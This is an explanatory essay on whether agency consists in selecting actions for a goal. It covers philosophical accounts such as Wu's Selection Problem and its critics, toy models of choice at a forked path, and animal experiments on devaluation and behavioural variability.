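# Selecting actions for a goal: is it the core of agency, and what kind of mind does it need?

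## What it means to select an action for a goal

In the most general sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* starts from this definition and notes that it is very broad, since anything that changes something else acts on it in a loose sense. Acid acts on metal, for example, but we don't call acid an agent. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have all wanted a narrower definition. One that recurs across these fields is that an agent selects and performs, from several possible actions, the one that serves its goal.

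Versions of this claim differ in how much they require of an agent. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor how well the execution is going. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, are more demanding. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to predict the probable results of each possible action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of the worth of each possible outcome weighted by its probability). Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat selecting behaviour by expected value as one of seven dimensions of agency, which also include planning, learning and autonomy, and a system can have more or less of each.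 A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef has a low but nonzero score on their scheme.

Other accounts leave selection out of the definition. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as any system that can promote its goals, which can include a single cell. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a family of biologically inspired views that treat life as the key to agency. On these views, an organism's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. The question is open enough that IVADO's May 2026 symposium, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, devoted its first session to the minimal conditions for speaking of agency.

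The claim combines three questions that could have different answers. Is selection what makes something an agent, or just something many agents do? Does selection require imagining futures and keeping a goal in mind while other things compete for control? Does it require a mind built like a human's? A system might select actions without imagining anything, and one that imagines futures might have nothing else in common with a human.

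### The terms

An *option* is an action open to a creature or system in a given situation. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* includes options in its definition of agency, which requires that an entity have viable alternative actions and be free to carry out at least two of them. *Selection* means choosing an option because of how it bears on a goal, so that a different goal would have changed the choice. It differs from *behavioural variability*, which means producing different actions in the same circumstances, whether or not the differences serve a purpose.

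A *goal* is an outcome that a system works towards, and the outcome's current value to the system guides what the system does. Neuroscientists often use a narrower definition. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) defines a goal as the internal representation of an outcome, chosen as a target because of its motivational value. The looser definition is the safer starting point, because the three questions include whether a system must represent its goals internally. A *habit* is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded there before, regardless of the outcome's current value.

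An *internal model* is stored information about which action leads to which outcome, in a form that allows predictions about actions not yet taken. It can be as small as a single entry, such as "the left path leads to food." Mannella and colleagues distinguish forward models, which run from an action to its outcome, from inverse models, which run from a desired outcome back to an action that would bring it about.

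*Cognitive architecture* is the lasting organisation of a mind: its memories, processes and controls, and how they connect. A separate store for particular past events would be part of a creature's architecture, but what the creature learned this week would not. Tomasello, in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), suggests that species on the evolutionary line to humans had a series of qualitatively distinct architectures for agency, each more complex than the last. If that is right, the human architecture came late in the series and is a poor starting point for studying agency. Pacherie, in *Agency* (2026), similarly complains that philosophy has made simpler forms of agency hard to describe in positive terms by taking human intentional action as the paradigm.

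### A fork in the path

Suppose a path forks. Going left gives food with probability 0.8, and going right gives water with probability 0.6. At first, food and water are each worth 1. Three simple devices reach this fork many times.

- The random chooser goes left or right with equal probability.
- The stored-value chooser keeps one number for each action, 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right. These are the average payoffs from its past visits. It has no record of whether the payoff was food or water.
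- The current-worth chooser keeps the outcomes and their probabilities (left: food, 0.8; right: water, 0.6). Each time it chooses, it multiplies the probability by what that outcome is worth at the moment.

The last two need a rule for turning values into choices. A common one is softmax, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use to describe people who mostly take the most valuable option but sometimes take a worse one, by mistake or to explore. With two options, as *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* points out, only the difference between the values matters:

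$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b(Q_L-Q_R))}$$

Here $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the values of going left and right, and $b$ sets how closely choice follows value. At $b=0$ the device picks at random, whatever the values. As $b$ grows, the probability that it takes the better option approaches 1. Let $b=5$. Before any meal, both value-based choosers have $Q_L-Q_R=0.8-0.6=0.2$. Multiplying by 5 gives 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, so both go left about 73% of the time.

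Now each device has a large meal, after which food is worth only 0.1. The stored-value chooser's two numbers stay the same, so its choice probabilities do too. For the current-worth chooser, the value of going left drops to $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, while going right is still worth 0.6. The difference is −0.52, so softmax puts the probability of going left at about 0.07.

| Chooser | Goes left before the meal | Goes left after the meal |
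|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Stored-value | 73% | 73% |
| Current-worth | 73% | 7% |

Someone who watched only before the meal could not tell the two value-based choosers apart, however long they watched. They also could not rule out a random responder with a fixed bias towards one option, which Wilson and Collins include in their set of models. If that bias were 73% to the left, its choices would have the same statistics as those of the other two.

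So the amount of variety in a device's behaviour does not show whether it is selecting actions for a goal. After the meal, the device that responds to its goal is the least varied of the three, and the random chooser is the most varied. If $b$ is raised from 5 to 50, the current-worth chooser almost always goes left before the meal and almost always goes right after it. Its behaviour has almost no variety at either stage, yet its choice depends entirely on what it stands to gain. The devices differ in how they respond when the goal changes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the same point about card players. A player can lose with a bad hand and still be the better decision-maker, which would show if the cards were different. In an example from *Agency from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones waters his lawn, and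 someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water. If he then changes how he waters it so that he still gets the lawn he wants, that is evidence that he was watering for the sake of the grass.

An even split between two options is ambiguous too. In a 1969 experiment reported in *Effects of raising rats on a liquid or solid diet*, Thompson and Leonard trained rats in a T-shaped maze to turn left for dry food when hungry and right for water when thirsty. They then withheld both food and water for 60 hours and let the rats choose. All 20 rats raised on solid food went to the food on all five trials. Ten rats raised mostly on a liquid diet made 28 turns towards food and 22 towards water, which looks random. But on the last two thirsty days of training, those ten rats had all gone to the water on the first trial of the day. The 28–22 split could easily come from rats that valued food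 and water about equally.

The rats' behaviour could also come from habit, which is a more serious problem for the fork test. They had practised turning left while hungry and right while thirsty, so hunger could have triggered "left" without the rats predicting food at all. In *A normative perspective on motivation*, Niv, Joel and Dayan propose that habits can steer an animal properly only in the motivational states it was in during training. If the stored-value chooser has one pair of numbers for "hungry" and another for "full", and practises in both states, it too will go left 7% of the time after a meal. The change in worth therefore has to be new to the animal. The test also has to come quickly. If the stored-value chooser moves its number a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, about four average visits to the now unappetising food bring the value of "left" below 0.6, after which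 it favours the water. Psychologists deal with both problems through outcome devaluation, in which they lower the worth of a reward and check whether the animal works less for it before it has any new experience of the result.

The fork test can show that a choice depends on a goal, but even a clean pass doesn't settle whose goal it is or whether that dependence is enough for agency. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 15 switches the heating off, so a different target changes what the device does. If the thermostat is ruled out because the temperature matters to its owner and not to it, the current-worth chooser must be ruled out too, since whoever set up the example decided what food and water are worth to it. Describing a system in terms of goals can also be useful because it is convenient. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological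 organization*, observe that such explanations can be shorter than an account of the underlying steps.

The current-worth chooser chooses with two multiplications. It does not picture the food, and it does not have to keep a goal active against distraction, because it can check its hunger whenever it chooses. But the fork is a very easy choice. A path with ten forks in a row has 1,024 routes, and comparing them might require *forward search*, using an internal model to work out the consequences of several options before acting. Choosing today for tomorrow's thirst might require *episodic simulation*, the detailed imagining of a specific future scene. Even if people use episodic simulation to make that choice, the choice may not require it.

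### Three strengths of "requires"

Much disagreement about what agency requires comes from using "requires" in different senses. In the strongest sense, a requirement is logical. For example, selection requires at least two options, because with only one there is nothing to select between. This holds whatever experiments show, so it needs no experimental support.

A weaker sense of necessity concerns flexible performance. In principle, a designer could replace the current-worth chooser with a table that lists the right action for every combination of worths. For two outcomes, each worth either 1 or 0.1, the table has four lines. For ten outcomes with ten levels of worth each, it has ten billion, while the current-worth chooser would need only ten probabilities and ten current worths. Adlam and colleagues argue on these grounds that a lookup table is infeasible in any complex setting, and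 that a system which succeeds across many environments must encode how the value of its actions depends on circumstances. An internal model would then be necessary in practice for anything that handles enough different goals well, though not for a creature that only ever chooses at a single fork. Mathematicians can try to prove how much of a model is necessary, and under what assumptions.

In its weakest sense, "requires" describes only how humans do something. If people choose badly after damage to some part of the brain, that is evidence that human choosing depends on that part, but little evidence that all choosing does. Similarly, a broken leg stops a person from travelling but doesn't show that travel requires legs. "Agency requires imagining the future" could easily be true of humans in this sense without being logically necessary.

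### Why people care, and what evidence could help

Much of the interest in agency comes from the practice of holding people responsible, and its nature is a long-standing issue in debates on free will and moral responsibility. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept of intentional action serves to focus evaluative concern. If someone would have done the same thing whatever the result, blaming them for aiming at that result seems misplaced. Animal welfare science already puts the concept of agency to practical use. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, define agency as the capacity for voluntary, self-generated, goal-directed behaviour that an animal is motivated to perform. They use this definition within the Five Domains Model for assessing animal welfare, whose fourth domain covers the animal's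 opportunities to exercise agency with its surroundings, other animals and people. By their definition, a keeper who supplies food, shelter and medicine but leaves the animal nothing to pursue has missed part of its welfare. Agency also matters in debates about the moral standing of other minds, because having goals that others can frustrate is one candidate for what gives a being interests. Requiring human-style foresight would exclude many animals, while a definition broad enough to include thermostats would make agency almost useless as a guide to whom to care about.

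Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. Philosophical argument can work out what belongs to the concept of agency, but it cannot establish what a rat does at a fork. Studies of variability can show whether variation in an animal's behavior serves a purpose. Theorems can cover every possible system that meets their assumptions. Devaluation experiments come closest to the test with the meal, and they can identify which animals respond to a changed goal, but not what goes on inside them. Brain recordings can pick up signs of options the animal has not yet taken, but activity that accompanies a choice may not help produce it. Studies of patients with brain damage provide a check on that, at least for human brains. In tests of foresight, researchers look for animals or young children that act on a need they do not have yet, and must then rule out an old habit that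 happens to fit. Researchers can also change the parts of a built system and run it again. If a built system selects actions for a goal without some piece of human mental equipment, that piece is not logically necessary.

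## Philosophical arguments that agency is selection among alternatives

The philosopher Wayne Wu argues in the 2023 book *Movements of the Mind* that having several possible actions is part of what acting is, not just common among agents. In *Précis of Movements of the Mind*, Wu calls solving a "Selection Problem" a metaphysically necessary feature of action. Because this claim covers every possible action, one clear example of an action with no alternatives would refute it.

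### Wu's argument from reflexes

The argument starts from the difference between reflexes and actions. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks. One input leads to one output, and the patient has nothing to settle. Wu, in *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, holds that the contrast between reflexes and actions entails the conclusion. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

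1. If only one path leads from what a creature takes in to what it does, its behaviour is a reflex.
2. Reflexes are not actions.
3. So whenever a creature acts, more than one path was open to it.

The Selection Problem consists of the paths open to a creature, and its action is the path it takes. In Wu's standard example, you see a cup and some keys on your desk, and you could pick up either one or push it away. The two inputs and two outputs give four possible paths, which Wu draws as lines joining each input to each output. To act at all, you have to take at least one of them. Real situations have many more paths (ten objects and five responses would give fifty). The inputs can also be memories or thoughts, and the output can be mental, such as committing a phone number to memory.

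Wu uses "bias" for any internal factor that explains why one path is taken rather than another. An intention to drink coffee is a bias towards picking up the cup, but biases can also work against intentions. In one of Wu's examples, described in Taylor's review of *Movements of the Mind*, someone knows that their anger at another person is unjustified and resolves to be nice, then lashes out at an innocent comment. Wu also discusses moderators of academic talks who tend to call on faculty before students. A rule that students get the first few questions is a counterbias, because it changes whom the moderator is looking for.

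These examples show that Wu's requirement is weaker than selection for a goal. The angry person solved a Selection Problem in a way that defeated the goal they had just set themselves. The random chooser at the fork in the path has no bias, so nothing in it explains why it went left. The stored-value chooser has a bias, its pair of numbers, even though it keeps heading for food that is now worth little to it. Under Wu's theory, neither device is an agent, because the inputs have to be mental states such as perceptions. But a rat that perceived the fork and then chose as the stored-value chooser does could qualify. So even if the argument is sound, it puts habits and goal-directed choices in the same class.

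### Intention and attention as parts of an action

Wu treats an intention as a kind of memory and as a part of the action that biases which path is selected, whereas many theories treat it as an earlier event that sets the action off. One argument for Wu's view is a thought experiment. Suppose you could make a person forget what they were doing, while they were doing it, by erasing one of their mental states. That state would be the intention. Their movement might continue for a moment, but they could no longer say what it was for. Wu links this to working memory, the small short-term store for information in current use. The psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram introduced the idea in 1960 to describe how people keep a plan in mind while carrying it out.

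If Wu is right about this, every intentional action involves some goal maintenance. Taylor doubts that this account fits intentions in general. People have far too many intentions like reading some Victorian novels next year to keep them all in working memory, which holds perhaps three or four items. If long-term memory holds them instead, Wu can't explain intention in general through working memory and the "central executive" that directs attention within it. Restricting the claim to intentions that are currently guiding an action avoids most of this problem, but plans would then need another account. *Motivation and Movements of the Mind* objects instead that Wu says too little about motivation. A bias explains why a creature took one path rather than another, but it need not explain why the result matters to the creature.

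The other part is attention, which Wu, in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, describes as the mind's selecting a target to guide a response. When you reach for a cup, you are visually attending to it if your sight of it guides your hand. On this view, any creature that links one input to a response is already attending to that input, because it has singled it out to guide the response.

Much of this isn't intended. You intend to reach for a glass, but you don't intend the exact rotation of your wrist. Psychologists often divide mental processes into controlled and automatic ones. Wu instead divides the features of a single action. A feature is controlled if it is part of what you intend, and automatic if it isn't. Expert radiologists, for example, intend to search an X-ray for anomalies, but they don't intend the particular eye movements that lead them to one. People without medical training look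 mostly at eye-catching details that have no medical importance.

### Actions with only one possible outcome

Peacocke (2024) objects in *Problems for Selection Problems* that earlier causes necessitate some intentional actions. If the alternatives in a Selection Problem must be causally possible, these actions don't solve one. Suppose a father sees his child fall into a pond, and his character and state of mind make jumping in the only thing that can happen next. He still jumps in intentionally. If determinism is true, earlier causes necessitate every action in this way.

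This is a problem for the first premise. To show that actions have several paths, Wu needs the claim that anything with only one path is a reflex, and the father looks like a counterexample. The converse, that reflexes have only one path, is not enough, because actions could also have only one path without being reflexes. (Similarly, salmon can swim and dogs are not salmon, but dogs can swim.) Peacocke argues that the contrast between reflex and action shows neither that Wu's conclusion is true nor that reflexes solve no selection problem.

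One reply is to use "possible" more loosely, so that shouting for help was possible for the father because he knew how, nothing around him prevented it, and he would have done it if he had thought it would work better. Similarly, a version of the current-worth chooser that always takes the better path is equally predictable, yet it takes the other path when the worths change. This reply makes alternatives compatible with determinism, but it blurs the contrast between actions and reflexes. A frightened animal startles more strongly at a noise than a calm one, so a reflex can also produce different outputs from the same input. If that counts as having alternatives, something else must separate actions from reflexes, perhaps that actions depend on what the creature is trying to achieve.

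The word "reflex" can mean a response that happens automatically or one that has only one possible output. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson's claim that the step from reasoning to choice is really a "distinctively rational reflex". The worry is that the conclusion arrives automatically, which is compatible with there having been many possible paths. Strawson can't mean that deliberation has only one possible output, because people deliberate their way to many different choices.

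Wu offers readers who reject the necessity claim a weaker thesis, that most actions that interest philosophers, for example in ethics, solve Selection Problems. This is hard to dispute, but it can't define agency because it allows for actions that don't solve Selection Problems.

### Is selecting something the agent does?

Peacocke's second objection is that Wu's account leads to an infinite regress. Forming an intention solves one selection problem, but acting on it requires solving more, about how to carry it out. If each of those solutions requires further solutions, no one could ever act.

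In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Henry raises a similar objection to Wu's earlier work, asking whether attention is an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it requires a further act of attention, because Wu holds that every action requires attention, and this leads to a regress. If it is a reflex, the agent isn't doing the selecting, and Wu holds that leaving selection to a mechanism inside the person would abolish agency.

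Wu responds by denying that attention is a separate piece of behaviour. In a passage Henry quotes, Wu writes that the selecting is "not an additional thing that the agent does". Similarly, shifting your weight is part of taking a step and doesn't require a smaller step first. Wu's account of automaticity provides the same kind of answer to Peacocke. You need an intention to reach for the glass, but not another one to rotate your wrist, so the series of intentions ends. Robyn Waller, commenting on Henry's paper, adds that a state can belong to the whole person without being an action or a reflex.

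Henry expects this answer and replies that attending is sometimes itself an action, as when you decide to attend to the corner of a page without moving your eyes. Wu proposes that you are then changing how you see the corner, and that attention guides the change. Experiments by Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) give this some support, since they found that attending to something can raise its apparent contrast.

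Henry thinks the neuroscience supports the opposite view. Some visual neurons respond at an intermediate rate when two stimuli fall within the area they monitor. When the subject attends to one stimulus in order to act on it, the neurons respond as if the other weren't there. According to *biased competition theory*, attention is the result of this competition between stimuli. Henry infers that the change in how you see the corner is part of attending to it, so attention can't be what guides the change. Wu replies that intention biases the competition and that attention is the sensory state that ends up guiding the response. Wu also denies that anyone attends without producing some output, such as an eye movement or a sharper perception.

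Henry suggests that attention, when it is an action, needs no further attention to guide it. Carolyn Jennings, another commentator, similarly proposes treating attention as a "pure" action that is exempt from needing such guidance. Either change would damage Wu's theory of attention but would do little to weaken the claim that actions have alternatives, because someone who intends to attend to the corner could have attended to the margin instead.

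### Modelling what would happen

A creature can solve a Selection Problem without predicting anything, but *Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026, *Mind & Language*) proposes a definition of agency that requires prediction. A functional kind is a class of things united by what they do, whatever they are made of, as clocks are. For Davoody Beni, the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, which represent what would happen if they did something they may never do. The article calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning that it is the one property that explains the many others agents share.

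Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, work out the same criterion using the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes self-organising systems as if they were avoiding surprising observations. The surprisal of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is its probability under the system's model. An observation with probability 0.8 has a surprisal of about 0.22, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of about 2.30. Variational free energy, $F$, is a quantity that is never lower than the surprisal:

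$$F \geq -\ln p(o)$$

A system can keep $F$ low by responding to what is happening now. Some systems also minimise *expected* free energy, which depends on the observations that would follow from actions they haven't taken. Beni and Friston attribute human-like agency only to systems that do this.

This criterion excludes the weather and evolution. Both can be described as minimising free energy, but neither has a model of what would happen if it did something else. It also excludes thermostats, which only respond to a gap between two temperatures. Cells that organise themselves into tissues are a contested case. The biologist Michael Levin describes them as having goals and agency, whereas Beni and Friston doubt that it is the same kind of agency as a whole organism's. On Beni and Friston's criterion, the answer depends on whether the cells have models that reach far enough into the future.

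By this definition, the stored-value chooser at the fork isn't an agent, because it has no record of what either path leads to. The current-worth chooser can work out, before going left, that going right would give water with probability 0.6. If its two-entry table counts as a counterfactual model, an extremely simple device qualifies as an agent. Davoody Beni, who describes the definition as deliberately flexible and inclusive and applies it to artificial systems too, may accept that. Excluding the device would require another condition, such as that its goals must be its own, and counterfactual models would then no longer be the whole essence of agency.

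The criterion also works better for agents than for actions. Someone who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job can model outcomes but evidently didn't do so on this trip. They are still an agent, and driving to the wrong office still seems to be something they did. The claim that counterfactual models explain what agents have in common would fail if animals that store only values turned out to be as flexible and persistent as animals that store outcomes.

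### Farnsworth's five conditions

The biologist Keith Farnsworth requires alternatives but not models. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* lists five conditions, all of which an agent must meet:

- **D1:** There is a definite entity that might be an agent.
- **D2:** It has viable alternative actions to select from.
- **D3:** Nothing prevents it from carrying out at least two of them.
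- **D4:** A non-random process inside it generates its "will", meaning the immediate cause of what it does.
- **D5:** In similar circumstances it may act otherwise, if it generates a different will.

The third condition faces a familiar kind of counterexample. Suppose someone decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. They couldn't have left, but staying seems to be their own doing. Farnsworth could answer that they were free to get up and try the handle, but that answer is harder to give if they also couldn't stand and didn't know it.

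D4 excludes the random chooser. D5 is close to the idea that a different goal would have changed the choice, but a creature can satisfy D5 through habit, as Thompson and Leonard's rats may have done.

Farnsworth then grades systems by "will-nestedness", the number of levels of control that come from within. A star scores 0 because its size results from pressure balancing gravity, and nothing in it stores a target. Bacteria such as *E. coli* score 1, since they regulate themselves but inherit the settings that evolution produced. An organism that learns a setting scores higher. Scores above 2 progressively require memory, action selection and an internal model of the self. In this account, a system can have some agency without an internal model, but needs one to have more agency.

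### Acting without comparing options

The most influential account of action in recent philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, doesn't involve alternatives. On this theory, something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. In the simplest version, these states are a desire for a goal and a belief about how to achieve it. Someone who wants tea and believes that boiling water is the way to get it can fill the kettle intentionally without having considered coffee. Unintentional actions derive from intentional ones. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting the burglar is an unintentional action of yours because you turned on the light intentionally.

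Philosophers have spent decades trying to say what "in the right way" requires. Suppose a waiter wants to get out of a shift and believes that dropping a tray would do it. The thought makes the waiter so nervous that the tray slips. The desire and belief caused the drop, but the waiter didn't drop the tray intentionally. Waller presents Wu's theory as partly a response to this problem, since an intention that is part of the action can guide it throughout.

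McGinn's *Action as Selection* attacks the causal theory more directly. A car can cause a bridge to collapse without selecting anything, whereas someone choosing dinner reviews the possibilities and picks one. McGinn concludes that producing an action is different from ordinary causation. But the current-worth chooser also picks one of two possibilities, using a couple of multiplications and a comparison. Every step is ordinary causation, so the contrast doesn't show that selection is more than causes arranged in a particular way. McGinn could insist that a real agent has to envisage the possibilities, but that would exclude much of what people do quickly, such as grabbing a falling glass.

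The standard theory also has difficulty accounting for animal agency. Donald Davidson, who did the most to develop it, thought only humans have the relevant beliefs and desires, because these require language. Other philosophers attribute such states to animals when that best explains their behaviour, though Kim Sterelny has argued that simpler drives sometimes explain it equally well. As the encyclopedia points out, the theory can also be taken to cover only intentional agency, which leaves room for more basic kinds.

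Harry Frankfurt's spider is an example of a more basic kind of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 1978 argument, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements serve to take it from one place to another. If someone moved its legs with strings, they could trace the same path, but the spider wouldn't be walking. To be walking, the spider has to guide the movement while it is happening, but it doesn't have to compare this route with another. Tyler Burge's "primitive agency" is similarly undemanding. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, a draft paper by Desmond (2023), describes it as functional, goal-directed behaviour by the whole organism.

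The spider probably isn't a counterexample to Wu, because a spider that can walk forwards can usually also stop or turn, and correcting its course means responding to one thing and not another. Wu would say that attention guides these movements. The spider is a much better counterexample to McGinn's view that the agent reviews the possibilities first, because a creature can have options without comparing them.

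### Is being goal-directed enough?

Some biologists and philosophers go further and count every organism as an agent because its behaviour is directed at goals. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* defends such a view and attributes the neglect of organisms' own activity to the rise of mechanistic thinking since the seventeenth century. Denis Walsh, whom Desmond quotes, defines agency as the capacity to pursue a goal state and sustain it despite disturbances.

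Definitions like this need a restriction on what counts as a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and it returns there after a nudge. Desmond's objection goes deeper than such examples. Natural selection can produce goal-directed behaviour by building in a rule for what to do in each situation, which Desmond writes as

$$B = f(\Gamma)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the sensory input and $B$ the behaviour. If a computable rule of this kind covers everything a bacterium does, then evolution has "pre-decided" its behaviour, and the bacterium is no more the cause of it than a robot lawnmower is of its mowing. Goal-directedness would then fail to separate what an organism does from what its parts do as a matter of biological function.

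Desmond proposes instead that agency consists in weighing several goals when none of them dictates what to do. A gazelle is feeding when a lion comes near, and for a moment it neither flees nor goes back to eating. Evolution has given it the goals of eating and staying safe but hasn't settled what to do in this exact situation. The gazelle might move a short distance and watch whether the lion follows. On this view, agency lies in how the gazelle breaks the tie between its goals, and breaking the tie doesn't require mental representations. Desmond admits that a rock balanced on a precipice also breaks a tie when it tips over, so agency must involve something more.

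Desmond also denies that maximising utility is deliberation, because once the utilities and the decision rule are fixed, only calculation remains. So for Desmond the current-worth chooser is not an agent, whereas Adlam and colleagues require agents to choose by expected utility.

The argument from pre-decision is weaker than the lawnmower example suggests. Evolution may well explain why gazelles have a mechanism for weighing danger against hunger, but a gazelle could still be using that mechanism to choose. The two explanations answer different questions, and they conflict only if nothing else can be responsible for how an agent works, which would exclude humans too. Still, Desmond is right that goal-directedness alone doesn't distinguish a choice from a well-designed response. Desmond also mentions a possible solution, which is to look at how an organism behaves in environments its ancestors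 never faced. If it does well there, natural selection can't have prepared that particular response. This resembles the requirement that a change in a reward's value be new to the animal.

DiFrisco and Gawne are more dismissive in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They criticize the claim that all organisms, including those without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They call this idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology, and their subtitle describes agency as "a concept without a research program". In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof but says that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target.

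Ball has a point, since one can call a bacterium an agent without thinking that its chemistry leaves anything unexplained. But if "agent" just means an organism that regulates itself, the label adds little to what biologists already knew about bacteria. DiFrisco prefers to keep the word for psychology, and told Quanta Magazine, for *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), that agency is a psychological concept that people have traditionally applied to human behaviour. The article reports that DiFrisco thinks a creature that can't consciously reflect on its options lacks true agency. That is a very demanding standard. A rat that stops working for a food as soon as the food loses its worth would not be an agent unless it could also reflect on what it was doing. Its behaviour would still depend on a goal, through mechanisms that biologists can study, and DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism gives no reason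 to doubt that.

### Which parts turn on facts

Argument alone can establish how these requirements are related, and no experiment could overturn the conclusions. A creature must have options in order to compare them, but it can have options without comparing them. It can also compare two options by their stored values without predicting what either would lead to. So the claim that agents select among alternatives doesn't by itself imply that they imagine the future.

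Part of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "agent" means. Two philosophers may disagree about whether the spider is an agent but agree about everything it can do. The choice of definition then depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whom to hold responsible has reason to care about reflection and foresight, while a biologist comparing a spider with a bacterium may find a graded scale like Farnsworth's more useful.

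Other parts can be investigated empirically. Wu's contrast relies on reflexes having a single fixed output, and physiologists can check whether they do. Psychologists can test whether working memory holds the intentions that guide an action, and Henry's dispute with Wu depends partly on what happens in the visual system. The facts matter most for the view that agency requires modelling outcomes. Davoody Beni's definition would exclude all other animals if only humans could model outcomes, but it would apply much more widely if rats and insects can too. Reflecting on the meaning of "agent" cannot settle which animals have this ability.

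## Experiments and models that separate selection from variability

The knee-jerk reflex, one of the spinal stretch reflexes, varies in strength. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes experiments in which Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues trained mice, rats, monkeys and people to make such reflexes larger or smaller. The training works because the motor cortex, a part of the brain, keeps varying the strength of the reflex, so rewards can reinforce the stronger or weaker responses. This reflex therefore lacks the single fixed output that Wu's contrast relies on.

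### Variability that animals use and control

An animal with only one way of responding is easy to exploit. When a fish senses a sudden change in pressure on one side, it bends into a C shape and darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this response with a part of its body behind its head, so the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to catch this way. They detect faint air movements with a pair of organs called cerci and run away from the side the movement came from, but the exact angle varies so much that a predator can't predict it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, report that unpredictable escape paths also help desert rodents evade predators.

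Some of this variety may arise without any need to confuse predators, because an animal could take either of two directions that are about equally safe. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* attributes the several directions that prey favour to how the prey turns and where the predator's attack ends.

Fruit flies vary their behaviour even when nothing around them changes. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued flies to small copper hooks and hung each one in the middle of an evenly lit white cylinder. A meter recorded the fly's attempts to turn, which had no effect on what it saw. Thirteen flies flew for 30 minutes each and kept producing sudden bursts of turning force, which would have been sharp turns in free flight.

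The researchers wanted to know whether random noise could explain the timing of these turns, so they compared the flies with a series of random processes. The simplest is a Poisson process, in which a turn is equally likely at every moment, no matter how long ago the last one was. If there are $r$ turns per second on average, the probability of a gap longer than $t$ seconds is

$$P(\text{gap}>t)=e^{-rt}$$

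At an average of one turn per second, for example, only about 0.7% of gaps would last more than five seconds. The flies had too many long gaps to fit this pattern.

A Cox process, in which the rate of turning changes at random, can produce enough long gaps between turns. But its gaps don't depend on earlier ones, so shuffling them should make no systematic difference. Maye and colleagues shuffled the flies' gaps and found that the shuffled sequences were unlikely to reproduce a statistical property of the originals, their correlation dimension. The same test gave no such result for a simulated Cox process. They also tried a chain of random processes, each driving the next, which came closer, but the correlations between distant gaps were still weaker than in the flies.

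Finally, they used part of each record to predict the rest. Nonlinear models did this better than linear ones, which suggested that the turns come from an unstable system in the fly's brain that amplifies tiny differences. Such a system can be nearly impossible to predict even if it follows deterministic rules. The team didn't have a full model of it, though. They could tune a simulated agent to turn like a fly or to show the same nonlinear pattern, but not both. A later reanalysis with different measures, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also found low randomness in the flies' behaviour when there were no stimuli.

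This is good evidence against simple noise as the main source of the turns, but it doesn't show that the turns had a purpose, since the weather is also nonlinear and unstable and has none. Maye and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be a search strategy, because similar movements are mathematically optimal for finding sparse, randomly scattered resources. If so, the overall pattern has a function that evolution could have favoured, but a single left turn still needn't depend on anything the fly is trying to achieve.

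In experiments that Brembs describes, an infrared beam heats a tethered fly whenever it starts turning left and switches off when it turns right. The fly turns both ways equally often before training, but mostly turns right afterwards. A group of neurons in the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain, slows this narrowing of behaviour while the fly is also learning about stimuli around it. Brembs suggests that this keeps the fly's behaviour flexible in case the environment changes. The fly's brain can therefore adjust the variability of its behaviour according to results.

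Rewards can increase variability too. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, describes a 1969 study in which Karen Pryor and colleagues rewarded porpoises (actually rough-toothed dolphins) only for actions they had never performed before. The animals learned to produce new ones. In a more recent study, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative*, trainers rewarded twelve bottlenose dolphins for responding to a hand gesture with different behaviours of their own choosing, and several invented behaviours. In these studies, doing something different earned the reward, so variety can itself be a means to a goal. A cockroach's escape angle might vary just as much even if the cockroach has not learned that varying it is rewarded.

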